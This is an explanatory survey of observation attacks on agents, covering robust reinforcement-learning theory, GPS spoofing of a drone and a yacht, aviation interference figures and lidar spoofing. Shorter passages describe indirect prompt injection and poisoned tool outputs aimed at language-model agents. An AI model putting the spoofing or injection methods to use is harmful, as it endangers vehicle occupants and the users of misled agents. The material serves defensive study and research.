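# Attacks on What an Agent Perceives

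## How an agent can be misled without being given a false order

An observation attack makes an agent act wrongly by falsifying what it perceives. An agent is an automated decision-maker, such as a game-playing program, a self-driving car or a language model with a web browser. The attacker gives it no order and does not change its goal, its code or the facts of the world. The agent still chooses actions by its usual rule, but the rule yields a bad action because its input is false. Researchers have studied these attacks in three settings, each with its own literature: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards; the security of vehicles and industrial plants; and, most recently, language-model agents that read web pages and the output of software tools.

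### State, observation, action

An agent works in a loop. The world is in some true state, which the agent may not see directly. The agent receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, a screen image, or the text of a page, and then chooses an action. The action changes that state, and the agent receives a new observation.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a car that plans a route to its goal from GPS coordinates. The car's true state is its actual position on the road, its observation is the pair of coordinates from the receiver, and its action is a turn of the wheel. If the coordinates are somewhat off, a route that looks clear can run into a wall, because the car plans from the position the receiver shows but turns from its actual position.

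The other running example is a shopping agent, a language model that a user sends to buy, say, running shoes under $80 with a rating of at least 4.5 stars. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such tasks for testing agents and describes them in the same terms as the car's. The state is the condition of the shop's website, the observation reflects part of it, and each action leads to a new state and observation. According to *Web-Shepherd* (2025), a web agent observes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements. Neither shows whether the reviews come from real buyers.

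### The mathematical description

The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by three steps counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

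A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns what it knows into an action; π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The second form, the Bellman equation, splits the total into the next reward and the value of the state that follows. A natural measure of an attack's damage is how much it lowers the agent's value. For the car, a designer might reward progress and penalise collisions heavily. In *WebShop* (2022), a simulated store, the agent receives a single reward between 0 and 1 when it buys, calculated using product attributes that it cannot see. An agent that chose badly because of a false description would get no warning from the reward before the purchase.

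In a plain MDP, the agent sees the state itself. The partially observed version, the POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s), the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s. A single observation may fit several states, so a good policy uses the history of observations or a belief, which summarizes that history as a probability for each candidate state. Much of the work on web agents uses this model, sometimes without the reward. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) keeps the hidden state, the observation function and the transitions but omits rewards. Its episodes end when the agent decides to stop, hits an error, repeats itself too often or runs out of steps.

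Suppose an agent is estimating whether the car is in the inner or the outer lane. Both are equally likely at first, and the receiver gives the correct lane nine times in ten, with independent errors. One reading of "inner" raises the probability of the inner lane from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99% (0.81 divided by 0.82). If the errors are random, this is what the agent should conclude.

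### Why an opponent is not noise

If the car is in the outer lane and an attacker sends "inner" every time, the agent is 99% sure of the wrong lane after two readings. Further readings would normally correct random errors, but here each one strengthens the false belief.

A more pessimistic noise model does not fix this. As long as the agent assumes that the receiver is right more than half the time, an attacker who always lies will still lead it to the wrong lane, only more slowly. If the agent assumes that the receiver is right exactly half the time, it learns nothing from the readings. If it assumes that the receiver is usually wrong, the attacker can mislead it by letting the true readings through.

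Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the observation probabilities of a POMDP, O(o | s), cannot capture the worst case. If the policy and the attacker's rule for falsifying readings are both fixed, they combine into one rule that maps true states to actions, which ordinary MDP theory can handle. But a real opponent may study the policy first and then pick the most damaging reading for it. The worst reading therefore varies with the policy, which O(o | s) does not take into account.

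The usual remedy is to plan for the minimum instead of the average. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defenses, give the aim of robust reinforcement learning as

max over π of ( min over δ of J(π, δ) )

where J is the expected return and δ a disturbance from some allowed set. The designer looks for the policy whose worst case is best. In their formula δ disturbs the transitions or the rewards; for an observation attack it would be the choice of false reading, the case for which Zhang, Chen and colleagues devised the state-adversarial MDP.

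### Neighbouring kinds of attack

Other attacks can cause the same crash or bad purchase. The most familiar is the false order. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term direct prompting for attacks in which the attacker is the main user of a language model and types the harmful instructions. In a planted command, usually called indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a page that the agent will read as data. The command comes in through the observation channel and often harms the agent's own user. A page that contains no instruction, only a false price or an invented review, is a case of false data.

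An attacker can also poison an agent before it is in use, by corrupting the examples it learns from so that it learns the wrong policy. In an observation attack, the policy is already fixed and the attacker corrupts the agent's inputs during operation. Many defenses depend on this difference. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024), for instance, assumes that the adversary appears only at test time, so the agent can see true states throughout training.

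Rewards are another target. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers altered the reward signal during learning until the agent adopted a policy that suited the attacker. Others have altered the agent's chosen actions before they reached the environment, or manipulated the model's parameters.

The last related case is a real change to the environment, which is easy to confuse with an observation attack. If someone adds weight to a robot's arm, the arm moves differently, and the robot may fail even if it perceives its position perfectly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues distinguish the two cases. In the older theory of robust MDPs, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities change to its disadvantage. An observation attack leaves the transitions unchanged and makes the agent see something false.

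The distinction between attacking the observation and attacking the state is not always sharp, and papers draw it differently. Wu and colleagues group corrupted observations, altered environments and corrupted training data as attacks on the "state space", and many papers say "state perturbation" when only the observation changes. Physical tampering is also hard to classify. A sticker on a road sign alters a real object but not the road's speed limit. Similarly, a seller who edits a product page changes the website, which *DeepShop* treats as the state, but not the shoes being sold. A sensible test is to call it an attack on the observation if the fact the observation is supposed to convey is unchanged and the agent receives a false version of it.

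### Limits on the attacker

If an attacker could replace every observation with anything, the agent would be blind and there would be little to study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore give each true state s a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may substitute for it, typically states close to s. Such a limit is called a perturbation budget. It is an assumption about the attacker, so any guarantee that depends on it holds only if the attacker stays within the limit.

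For numerical observations, the budget is normally a distance. Suppose the car is at the point (100, 50), in metres, and the attacker makes the receiver show (103, 54). The shift is 3 metres in one coordinate and 4 in the other. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, which is 4. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. A budget of 4.5 would therefore allow this false reading under the l-infinity norm but not under the l2 norm.

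With images, the l-infinity and l2 distances differ much more. If an attacker changes each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01, the l-infinity distance is 0.01 and the l2 distance is 1. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel value by 1, the l2 distance is still 1, but the l-infinity distance rises a hundredfold, to 1. An l-infinity budget therefore suits an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, while an l2 budget limits the total change and lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, write the l2 budget as ‖φₜ‖₂² ≤ B², where φₜ is the change to the observation at step t and B is the budget for that step; other work sets one budget for a whole episode. They also point out that image researchers commonly use a small norm to stand for "a person would not notice", and that attacks with large budgets are practical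 in some domains, for example where someone can place a conspicuous patch in a camera's view.

Distances of this sort do not work well for text. Changing "$80" to "$800" adds one character, and so can a harmless typo. For the shopping agent, a more natural limit is on the number of corrupted sources. For example, the attacker might control at most two of the ten pages the agent consults, but can write anything on those two. The same kind of limit works for a vehicle with several sensors. It is similar to the l0 distance, which counts how many entries of an observation have changed and ignores by how much. However, one person can run many websites, so ten pages may represent far fewer than ten independent sources.

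### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

Besides a budget, an analysis needs an assumption about how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between; one might know a model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to find out how bad the worst case is.

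The most important test of a defense is an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defense and designs an attack against it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defenses that looked good against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. In one project they cite, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defenses with attacks built for the purpose. Tests that use only attacks older than the defense are therefore rather easy to pass.

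Knowing how an agent works is separate from having access to its inputs. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that observation attacks assume the attacker can intercept and modify the input stream before the agent acts, which is impractical in many real applications. This objection is strong for a program whose inputs never leave one computer. It is much weaker for a satellite receiver, which takes its signals from the open air, and it barely applies to a shopping agent, since anyone can publish a web page that the agent might read.

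Researchers most often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome they wanted. If a shopping agent runs 200 tasks under attack and buys the attacker's product in 30 of them, the rate is 15%. When the attacker only wants the agent to do badly, as in most reinforcement-learning studies, researchers report the fall in total reward instead.

An attack's success rate means little unless one knows what counted as an attempt and as a success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. For vehicles, "success" may mean that a false object appeared in one sensor's output, or that the car braked. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that a false object in a sensor's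 output does not guarantee that the car will brake, because later processing may filter out the error. One also needs to know the agent's clean performance, meaning how well it does when nobody is attacking, because a shopping agent that never buys anything has an attack success rate of zero.

### The three settings

In reinforcement-learning research, the agent is usually a neural network in a simulated world, and the observation is a list of numbers or a grid of pixels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used ten environments, from Atari games to continuous control tasks. Simulation lets researchers state the attack budget exactly, compute the return and repeat an experiment thousands of times, so most of the theory comes from this research. In ordinary image recognition, a misread picture is a single error, but *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that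 perturbations compound along an agent's trajectory, because a false reading leads to a wrong action, which leads to a state from which the next decision may be harder.

To mislead a vehicle or industrial system, an attacker has to get a false signal through its physical sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an architecture that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones broadly share. Satellite receivers, motion sensors, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed the modules that work out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Other modules then predict, plan and control the motion. Many vehicles combine several sensors, so a false signal must dominate the combined estimate before it can affect the steering. Time is also short, since a drone may run its stabilising controller hundreds of times a second. In an industrial plant, the sensors measure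 pressure, flow and temperature, and the system opens valves or changes pump speeds. In both cases, the defender can check readings against physical limits, because a car cannot jump sideways by a kilometre and a full tank cannot empty in an instant.

A language-model agent reads its observations as text and images. Software around the model sends it a prompt, carries out the tool call that the model produces (a search, a click, a database query) and puts the result into the next prompt. The user's request and the content of a stranger's web page therefore enter the model by the same route, and the page can contain anything. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who corrupt the output of tools to surround the agent with a fake world of poisoned search results and fabricated references. Developers connect agents to tools to ground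 their answers in reality, but Zhan and colleagues argue that agents are tested "for performance, not for skepticism".

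## What is proved about decisions made on falsified states

Most of the theory of observation attacks builds on the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of permitted false readings for each state s. At each step the adversary sees the true state s and picks a reading ν(s) from B(s). The agent chooses its action with probabilities π(a | ν(s)), and the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

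### Finding the worst attack

Suppose that the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. Such a policy is called stationary and Markovian, or memoryless for short. Its value under the worst adversary, written Ṽ, satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state s. The minimum selects the false state that leads to the most harmful mix of actions, counting both immediate and future losses. One can solve the equation by starting with zero for every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most 100 at the start and falls below 1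 within 459 rounds.

The adversary faces a Markov decision process (MDP), because a fixed agent is part of the adversary's environment. In state s, the adversary's action is to choose the falsified state ŝ, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a). By standard MDP theory, some adversary is worst from every starting state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. An attacker who varies the falsification over time therefore cannot hurt a fixed memoryless policy more than the best unchanging attack does.

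It also follows that anyone with a reinforcement-learning algorithm can train an attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did so for simulated walking robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The strongest earlier attack made the robots stop, whereas the learned one made them move backwards. The attacker had to run the agent many times but did not need to see inside it. The paper also describes an agent on a small grid, with a policy computed from exact tables rather than a neural network. The agent normally reached its target, but it repeatedly ran into a trap when the adversary could shift its observed position by one cell. The weakness was therefore in the policy itself, and a better neural network would not have removed it.

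McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to attackers who can also change the true state, the action or the reward. The attacker may also want something other than the agent's failure, such as making it follow a chosen policy. They prove that the best attack can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. In their demonstration, an agent had 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid, earning 1 point for each step at the goal and losing 20 for entering lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the highest possible total was 3. An attacker who could falsify the agent's position only in two corner regions reduced the agent's total to −100, but a route that avoided both regions still earned 3.

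### Three states and no best policy

Finding the best policy is much harder than finding the worst attack on a given one, and a best policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 1 in S2 and S3 but 0 in S1. "Move" goes from S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 back to S1, and gives a reward of 1 only when leaving S1. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

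Without an attacker, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3, which earns 100 from every start. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves. Each of these actions earns zero. An agent that tosses a coin at every step ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot influence it. It earns half a point per step on average, or 50 in total.

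The table gives the value of several policies under the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues calculate the first four values, and the same equations give the values for the two weighted coins.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
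| Stay with probability 90% | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 99% | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but that is no longer true here. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and the adversary can reduce the value of each to zero by showing whichever state triggers the wrong action. Neither of the other two, "always stay" and "always move", matches the coin toss from every starting state.

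No random policy is best from every start either. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, because "always stay" does. It would then have to stay whatever it observed, since the adversary could show it any state while it was in S2 or S3. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1, where a coin toss earns 50. Staying 99% of the time is better from S2 and S3 than staying 90% of the time, but worse from S1. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves that there may also be no best policy when several agents act together.

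Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such cases hardly matter in practice. They consider an adversary that may replace state s with ŝ only if both have the same best action. The ordinary optimal policy then acts correctly whatever the adversary shows it, and it is the best policy under attack from every starting state. They argue that in complex tasks the states that break this condition are rare enough to neglect. They attribute the failures of trained agents instead to errors in the agents' estimated values. Training makes these errors small on average, but an attacker looks for the places where they are large.

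This is convincing for faint noise on a game screen, because the noise does not change where the ball is or what a perfect player would do. It is less convincing when the false observation is a possible state that calls for a different action. In the 2021 grid, the correct turn in one cell could be wrong in the next. A false GPS position a few metres away can put a car on the wrong side of a junction.

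### What memory changes

The impossibility proof of 2020 covers only memoryless policies. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, show that in the three-state example no policy is best from every start, even if the agent remembers its earlier observations. A policy that is best from every start would have to earn some reward when the agent starts in S1. So if the agent starts in S1 and the adversary reports truthfully, there must be some number n of "S1" reports after which the agent moves with positive probability. If the agent instead starts in S3 and the adversary reports S1 n times, the agent has exactly the same history, so it may move and lose reward that it would have kept by staying.

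The difficulty disappears if the probability of each starting state is specified in advance. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that some policy then always achieves the best worst-case value, provided that both the agent and the adversary may use memory and randomness. This policy and a suitable adversary strategy form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. To compute an approximate equilibrium, they split each step into two, one where only the adversary's choice matters and one where only the agent's does. This turns the problem into a type of game that an existing solver can handle. The solver tightens upper and lower bounds on the game's value until they are close enough.

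Giving memory to both sides can help either the agent or the adversary. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the agent's expected value fell from 0.25 when both sides were memoryless to 0 when both had memory, because the adversary could then fit its false report to the agent's first action. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent. Its value was 0.857 without an attack, 0.759 under attack with both sides memoryless, and 0.817 under attack with memory on both sides, so memory recovered more than half of the loss. The researchers first had to make the game harder to play without looking at the screen, because under the default settings a fixed sequence of moves was optimal and false images could do no harm.

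Exact solutions of this kind are practical only for short games. Adding two steps to a randomly generated game multiplied the solving time by roughly 20 to 30. A ten-step game with four actions per step had 3.1 million states and took about 37 minutes to solve on one processor core.

### How much value an attack can cost

A designer who cannot find the best policy may settle for one that loses little under attack. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by how much the agent's behaviour can change when the adversary replaces the true state with an allowed false one. They measure the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences in probability. If the agent brakes with probability 70% at s and 60% at ŝ, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest such distance over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). Their result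 is that, for every state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, where α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] max |R|

For γ = 0.99 and rewards of size at most 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. But no policy can lose more than 200, the difference between earning 1 at every step and earning −1 at every step, so the bound is informative only when D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. This requires the agent's action probabilities to hardly change under any allowed falsification in every state, even those it almost never visits.

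The constant α needs a small correction. The proof uses a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) about how far the returns of two policies can differ. Zhang and colleagues leave out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term of that theorem. With the factor restored, α becomes 2 max |R| / (1 − γ)², or 20,000 in the example. The conclusion is the same but easier to state: the bound is informative only when D is less than 1 − γ.

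For a deterministic policy, D is 0 if no allowed falsification ever changes the agent's action, and 1 if even one does in any state. When D is 0 the agent loses nothing, and when D is 1 the bound is too loose to be useful. In the three-state example, the ordinary optimal policy has D = 1 and loses 100, while the bound allows a loss of about 20,000.

However, the bound is not always so loose. Suppose that the right action earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a single wrong action earns −1 and leads to a state that gives −1 at every step from then on. If falsified observations cause a wrong action one time in 1,000, the agent loses about 18 points, and the corrected bound is 20. If they cause one in 100, it loses about 100 points, half of the maximum possible loss. Small changes in behaviour can greatly reduce the agent's total reward when mistakes are irreversible and the agent acts for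 a long time. The bound is still a useful guide for training, and Zhang and colleagues use it to justify penalising an agent for behaving differently in neighbouring states.

### The agent commits first

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. The agent leads by fixing its policy, and the attacker follows, knowing both the policy and the true state. The agent sees only the falsified state. This order of play fits deployed agents, since an attacker can study them before acting. Sun and Zheng define an equilibrium policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state, when each policy faces its own worst attacker. The three-state example shows that such a policy does not always exist,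 so they look for an approximation.

Their agent assumes that the true state lies within some distance ε of the state it observes. It then takes the action with the best worst case:

π(ŝ) = the action a that maximises ( min over s̄ within ε of ŝ of Q(s̄, a) )

Here Q(s̄, a) is the value of taking action a in state s̄ and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a car may be in either of two lanes. Keeping its speed is worth 10 in the inner lane and −50 in the outer one, while slowing down is worth 4 in both. The worst-case value is −50 for keeping speed and 4 for slowing down, so the agent slows down, even if the receiver reports that the car is in the inner lane. Sun and Zheng also use earlier observations to shorten the list of candidate states, which makes the agent less cautious.

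Pessimism has a price, because the imagined worst state can be as far as 2ε from the true one. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, the long-run gap between the pessimistic agent under attack and the best agent without an attack is at most

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² × Δ, where Δ = 2εγ ( l_r + l_p |S| R_max / (1 − γ) )

In this formula, l_r and l_p limit how fast the rewards and transition probabilities change, |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest reward. The bound shrinks to zero as ε does. But with γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,900, and Δ also grows with the number of states, so the formula rarely gives a useful figure for a realistic task. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful in the cases that matter most, because a car that just misses a wall receives a very different reward from one that just touches it.

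McMahan and colleagues also adopt the leader-follower view. They advise against preparing for one particular attack, since an attacker could lie about its method to lure the agent into a policy that suits the attacker. But they prove that even an approximately optimal defense against the worst attack is NP-hard to compute, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. If the agent sees the true state and a purely hostile attacker can tamper only with states, actions and rewards, an optimal defense can be computed in polynomial time in many cases. Falsified observations make the defender's problem much harder than the attacker's.

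### Opponents who adapt

If the agent learns during the attack, or the attacker reacts to changes in the agent's policy, neither side faces a fixed opponent. The usual measure is then regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single policy would have earned. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) analyses opponents whose response depends on a fading average of the agent's past policies. The agent divides its time into epochs and keeps one policy in each, starting with a warm-up that lets the opponent's response settle. The main part of the regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks. The result covers opponents in general, which could include an attacker who falsifies observations, but it requires the opponent's response to settle when the agent's policy does.

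*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) gives drones several robust policies and a rule for switching among them as attacks change. The supporting argument assumes that attacks do not shift the reward suddenly. An attacker could violate this assumption by behaving harmlessly for a long time and then striking once when the drone is close to an obstacle.

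### Where the assumptions fail

Most of the theory takes B(s) to be a fixed neighbourhood of the current state, which describes a sensor with bounded error quite well. A spoofer faces a different limit, because the plausibility of a false reading depends on the readings before it. A receiver may reject a GPS position that suddenly jumps by a kilometre, but a false position can drift the same distance over several minutes. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier events can affect which manipulations are feasible, but a set that depends only on the present state doesn't capture a slow drift.

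The basic model also assumes that the agent would see the true state if nobody interfered. Real sensors are noisy and incomplete, so the defender has to separate an attack from ordinary error. Sun and Zheng point out another mismatch, which can help the defender. In games played from pixels, adding a little noise to every pixel mostly produces images the game could never display. An agent that knows what valid images look like can use this against the attacker, an advantage it lacks when every false observation is itself a possible state. Their method also needs an unattacked environment for training and, in its basic form, a good estimate of the attacker's budget.

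The theory assumes an attacker who knows the true state at every step and often the whole policy. Someone transmitting a false satellite signal may not know exactly where the vehicle is, and a seller who posts a false product description does not know what the next shopping agent will look for. The seller also wants a sale and may not care whether the agent's user is satisfied. Guarantees against the worst attacker still hold against these weaker attackers if they stay within the same budget. The negative results are less certain to carry over, because they rely on an adversary who always chooses the right lie for the true state.

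Even a tiny edit to text can rightly change an agent's decision. Suppose a shopping agent may spend only $80, and an attacker changes a price from $79 to $81. A useful agent has to respond to prices, so the distance D between its behaviour on the true page and on the falsified page will be close to 1, far too large for the value bound to be informative. The condition of Li and colleagues also fails, because the false price changes which action is best.

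A language-model agent usually keeps earlier pages in its prompt, so it is not memoryless, and one false statement can influence many later decisions without further action by the attacker. Its designer also rarely has the list of states, the transition probabilities and the reward function needed to calculate the theory's worst-case values.

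## How sensors are spoofed in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants

The theory assumes that an attacker can choose from a set of false readings. For a physical sensor, that set depends on how the sensor measures, how close the attacker can get, and what the machine does with the reading.

### From a physical quantity to a movement

A transducer turns a physical quantity, such as light, pressure or acceleration, into an electrical signal. Electronics amplify and filter the signal and convert it into numbers. A state estimator combines those numbers with readings from other sensors and a model of how the machine moves to estimate the machine's position, speed or temperature. The controller compares this estimate with the target and moves a rotor, a rudder or a valve. If a drone should hover at 20 metres but the estimator puts it at 23, the controller makes it descend by 3 metres. If the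 drone was really at 20 metres, it ends up at 17 even though the controller worked correctly.

An attacker can introduce false values at three places. They can counterfeit the physical signal before it reaches the sensor, for instance by broadcasting false satellite signals. They can disturb the sensor itself, so that its output is wrong although the quantity it measures has not changed. Or they can alter the reading on its way from the sensor to the controller or from the controller to the operator's screen. The first two attacks usually require the attacker to be within range, but they do not require access to the machine's software. The third requires access to a network or a computer, and the attacker may be on another continent.

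Spoofing gives a receiver a false reading, while jamming drowns out the genuine signal and leaves it with none. A missing reading is easier to deal with, if someone notices. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, describe how the GPS antenna cable came loose on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. The unit switched to dead reckoning, which extrapolates from the last known position using only heading and speed. The crew did not notice, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket after drifting 31 km off its track. After the accident, bridge systems began to show a lost signal more clearly, but this does not help against spoofing because the signal never disappears.

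### A drone and a yacht

A satellite receiver computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so a signal that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes its satellite appear 30 metres further away. Someone who broadcasts a consistent set of counterfeit signals can therefore control the position the receiver reports. Military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable, but civil ones, as Bhatti and Humphreys explain, are unencrypted, carry no signature and follow a public specification.

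In December 2011 Iran captured an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that false GPS coordinates had brought it down. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, consider the claim highly questionable, but it made people ask how hard it would be to attack a civilian drone this way. On 19 June 2012 their group at the University of Texas tried such an attack at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified 10-pound drone of a kind police forces use, hovering about 18 metres above the ground. The transmitter was on a hilltop 620 metres away.

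The drone's receiver switched to the counterfeit signals at once. As its reported position drifted, the autopilot flew the opposite way to compensate, and when the false signals indicated a climb, the drone dropped. The false signals affected the drone's height even though it measured height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, because its estimator used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter. In *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, the University of Texas at Austin called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration of its kind.

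The group controlled the drone only briefly, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Once the GPS readings are false, the autopilot can no longer correct its own errors, so the attacker has to steer. That requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how the autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that fine control of a drone is difficult, although crashing one is not.

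In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys tested a slower attack on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its captain's agreement. The false signals shifted the ship's apparent position sideways at half a metre per second, as an ocean current might. The crew steered to correct the apparent drift and kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned track, while the ship itself moved away from it. The error reached 200 metres in about seven minutes. The researchers then increased the drift to 2 metres per second until the error reached 700 metres.

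They later ran the ship's logged readings through a detector that compares GPS with dead reckoning. The detector did not catch the slow stage before the error passed 200 metres. During the fast stage, it raised an alarm in time for four of the five test schedules. The risk depends on how much room a ship has. In their model, with one false alarm a month, the worst slow attack will probably succeed if an error of 400 metres is dangerous, as it might be near a harbour. If only errors above 7 km are dangerous, the risk is close to zero.

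The yacht test shows what a false position does to a ship, but not the range at which an attacker could produce one, because the transmitter was on the same ship as the antennas it targeted. The speed log was also broken, so the detector had to assume a constant speed. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that a working log would have changed the outcome. They think no detector using only a ship's usual navigation instruments could reliably catch a drift this slow before it became dangerous.

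### Incidents at sea and in the air

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their paper, nobody had confirmed a malicious spoofing attack, but false satellite signals have since become a routine problem. In June 2017, ships near the Russian Black Sea port of Novorossiysk reported GPS positions at an inland airport.

Most of the published counts concern aircraft. *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a November 2026 EconoTimes article, cites figures from a regional safety report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO counted 36,253 cases of GPS interference from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Of these, 25,756 were jamming and 10,497 were spoofing. Jamming had risen by 58% and spoofing by 375%. The Middle East and Europe were worst affected.

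A separate working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in the month from mid-July to mid-August 2024. That is almost four times the number of spoofing reports ICAO counted in 21 months, probably because the working group estimated how many flights were exposed, while ICAO counted only reports. Neither figure measures how often a crew or an autopilot acted on a false position. Much of the interference spills over from military operations, so whoever transmits the signals may not be targeting airliners. At White Sands, by contrast, someone watched the drone and adjusted the signals to its movements.

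More recent reports give fewer figures. BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026), published in June, describes hundreds of GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace, but "disruption" can mean jamming or spoofing. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a September report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined way to monitor all such threats in real time and had not finished assessing the risks. Without such monitoring, the counts will depend largely on what crews notice and report.

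### Adding and hiding objects in a lidar scan

A lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Thousands of these measurements in different directions make up a point cloud, which software searches for cars and pedestrians. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, whether or not anything is there.

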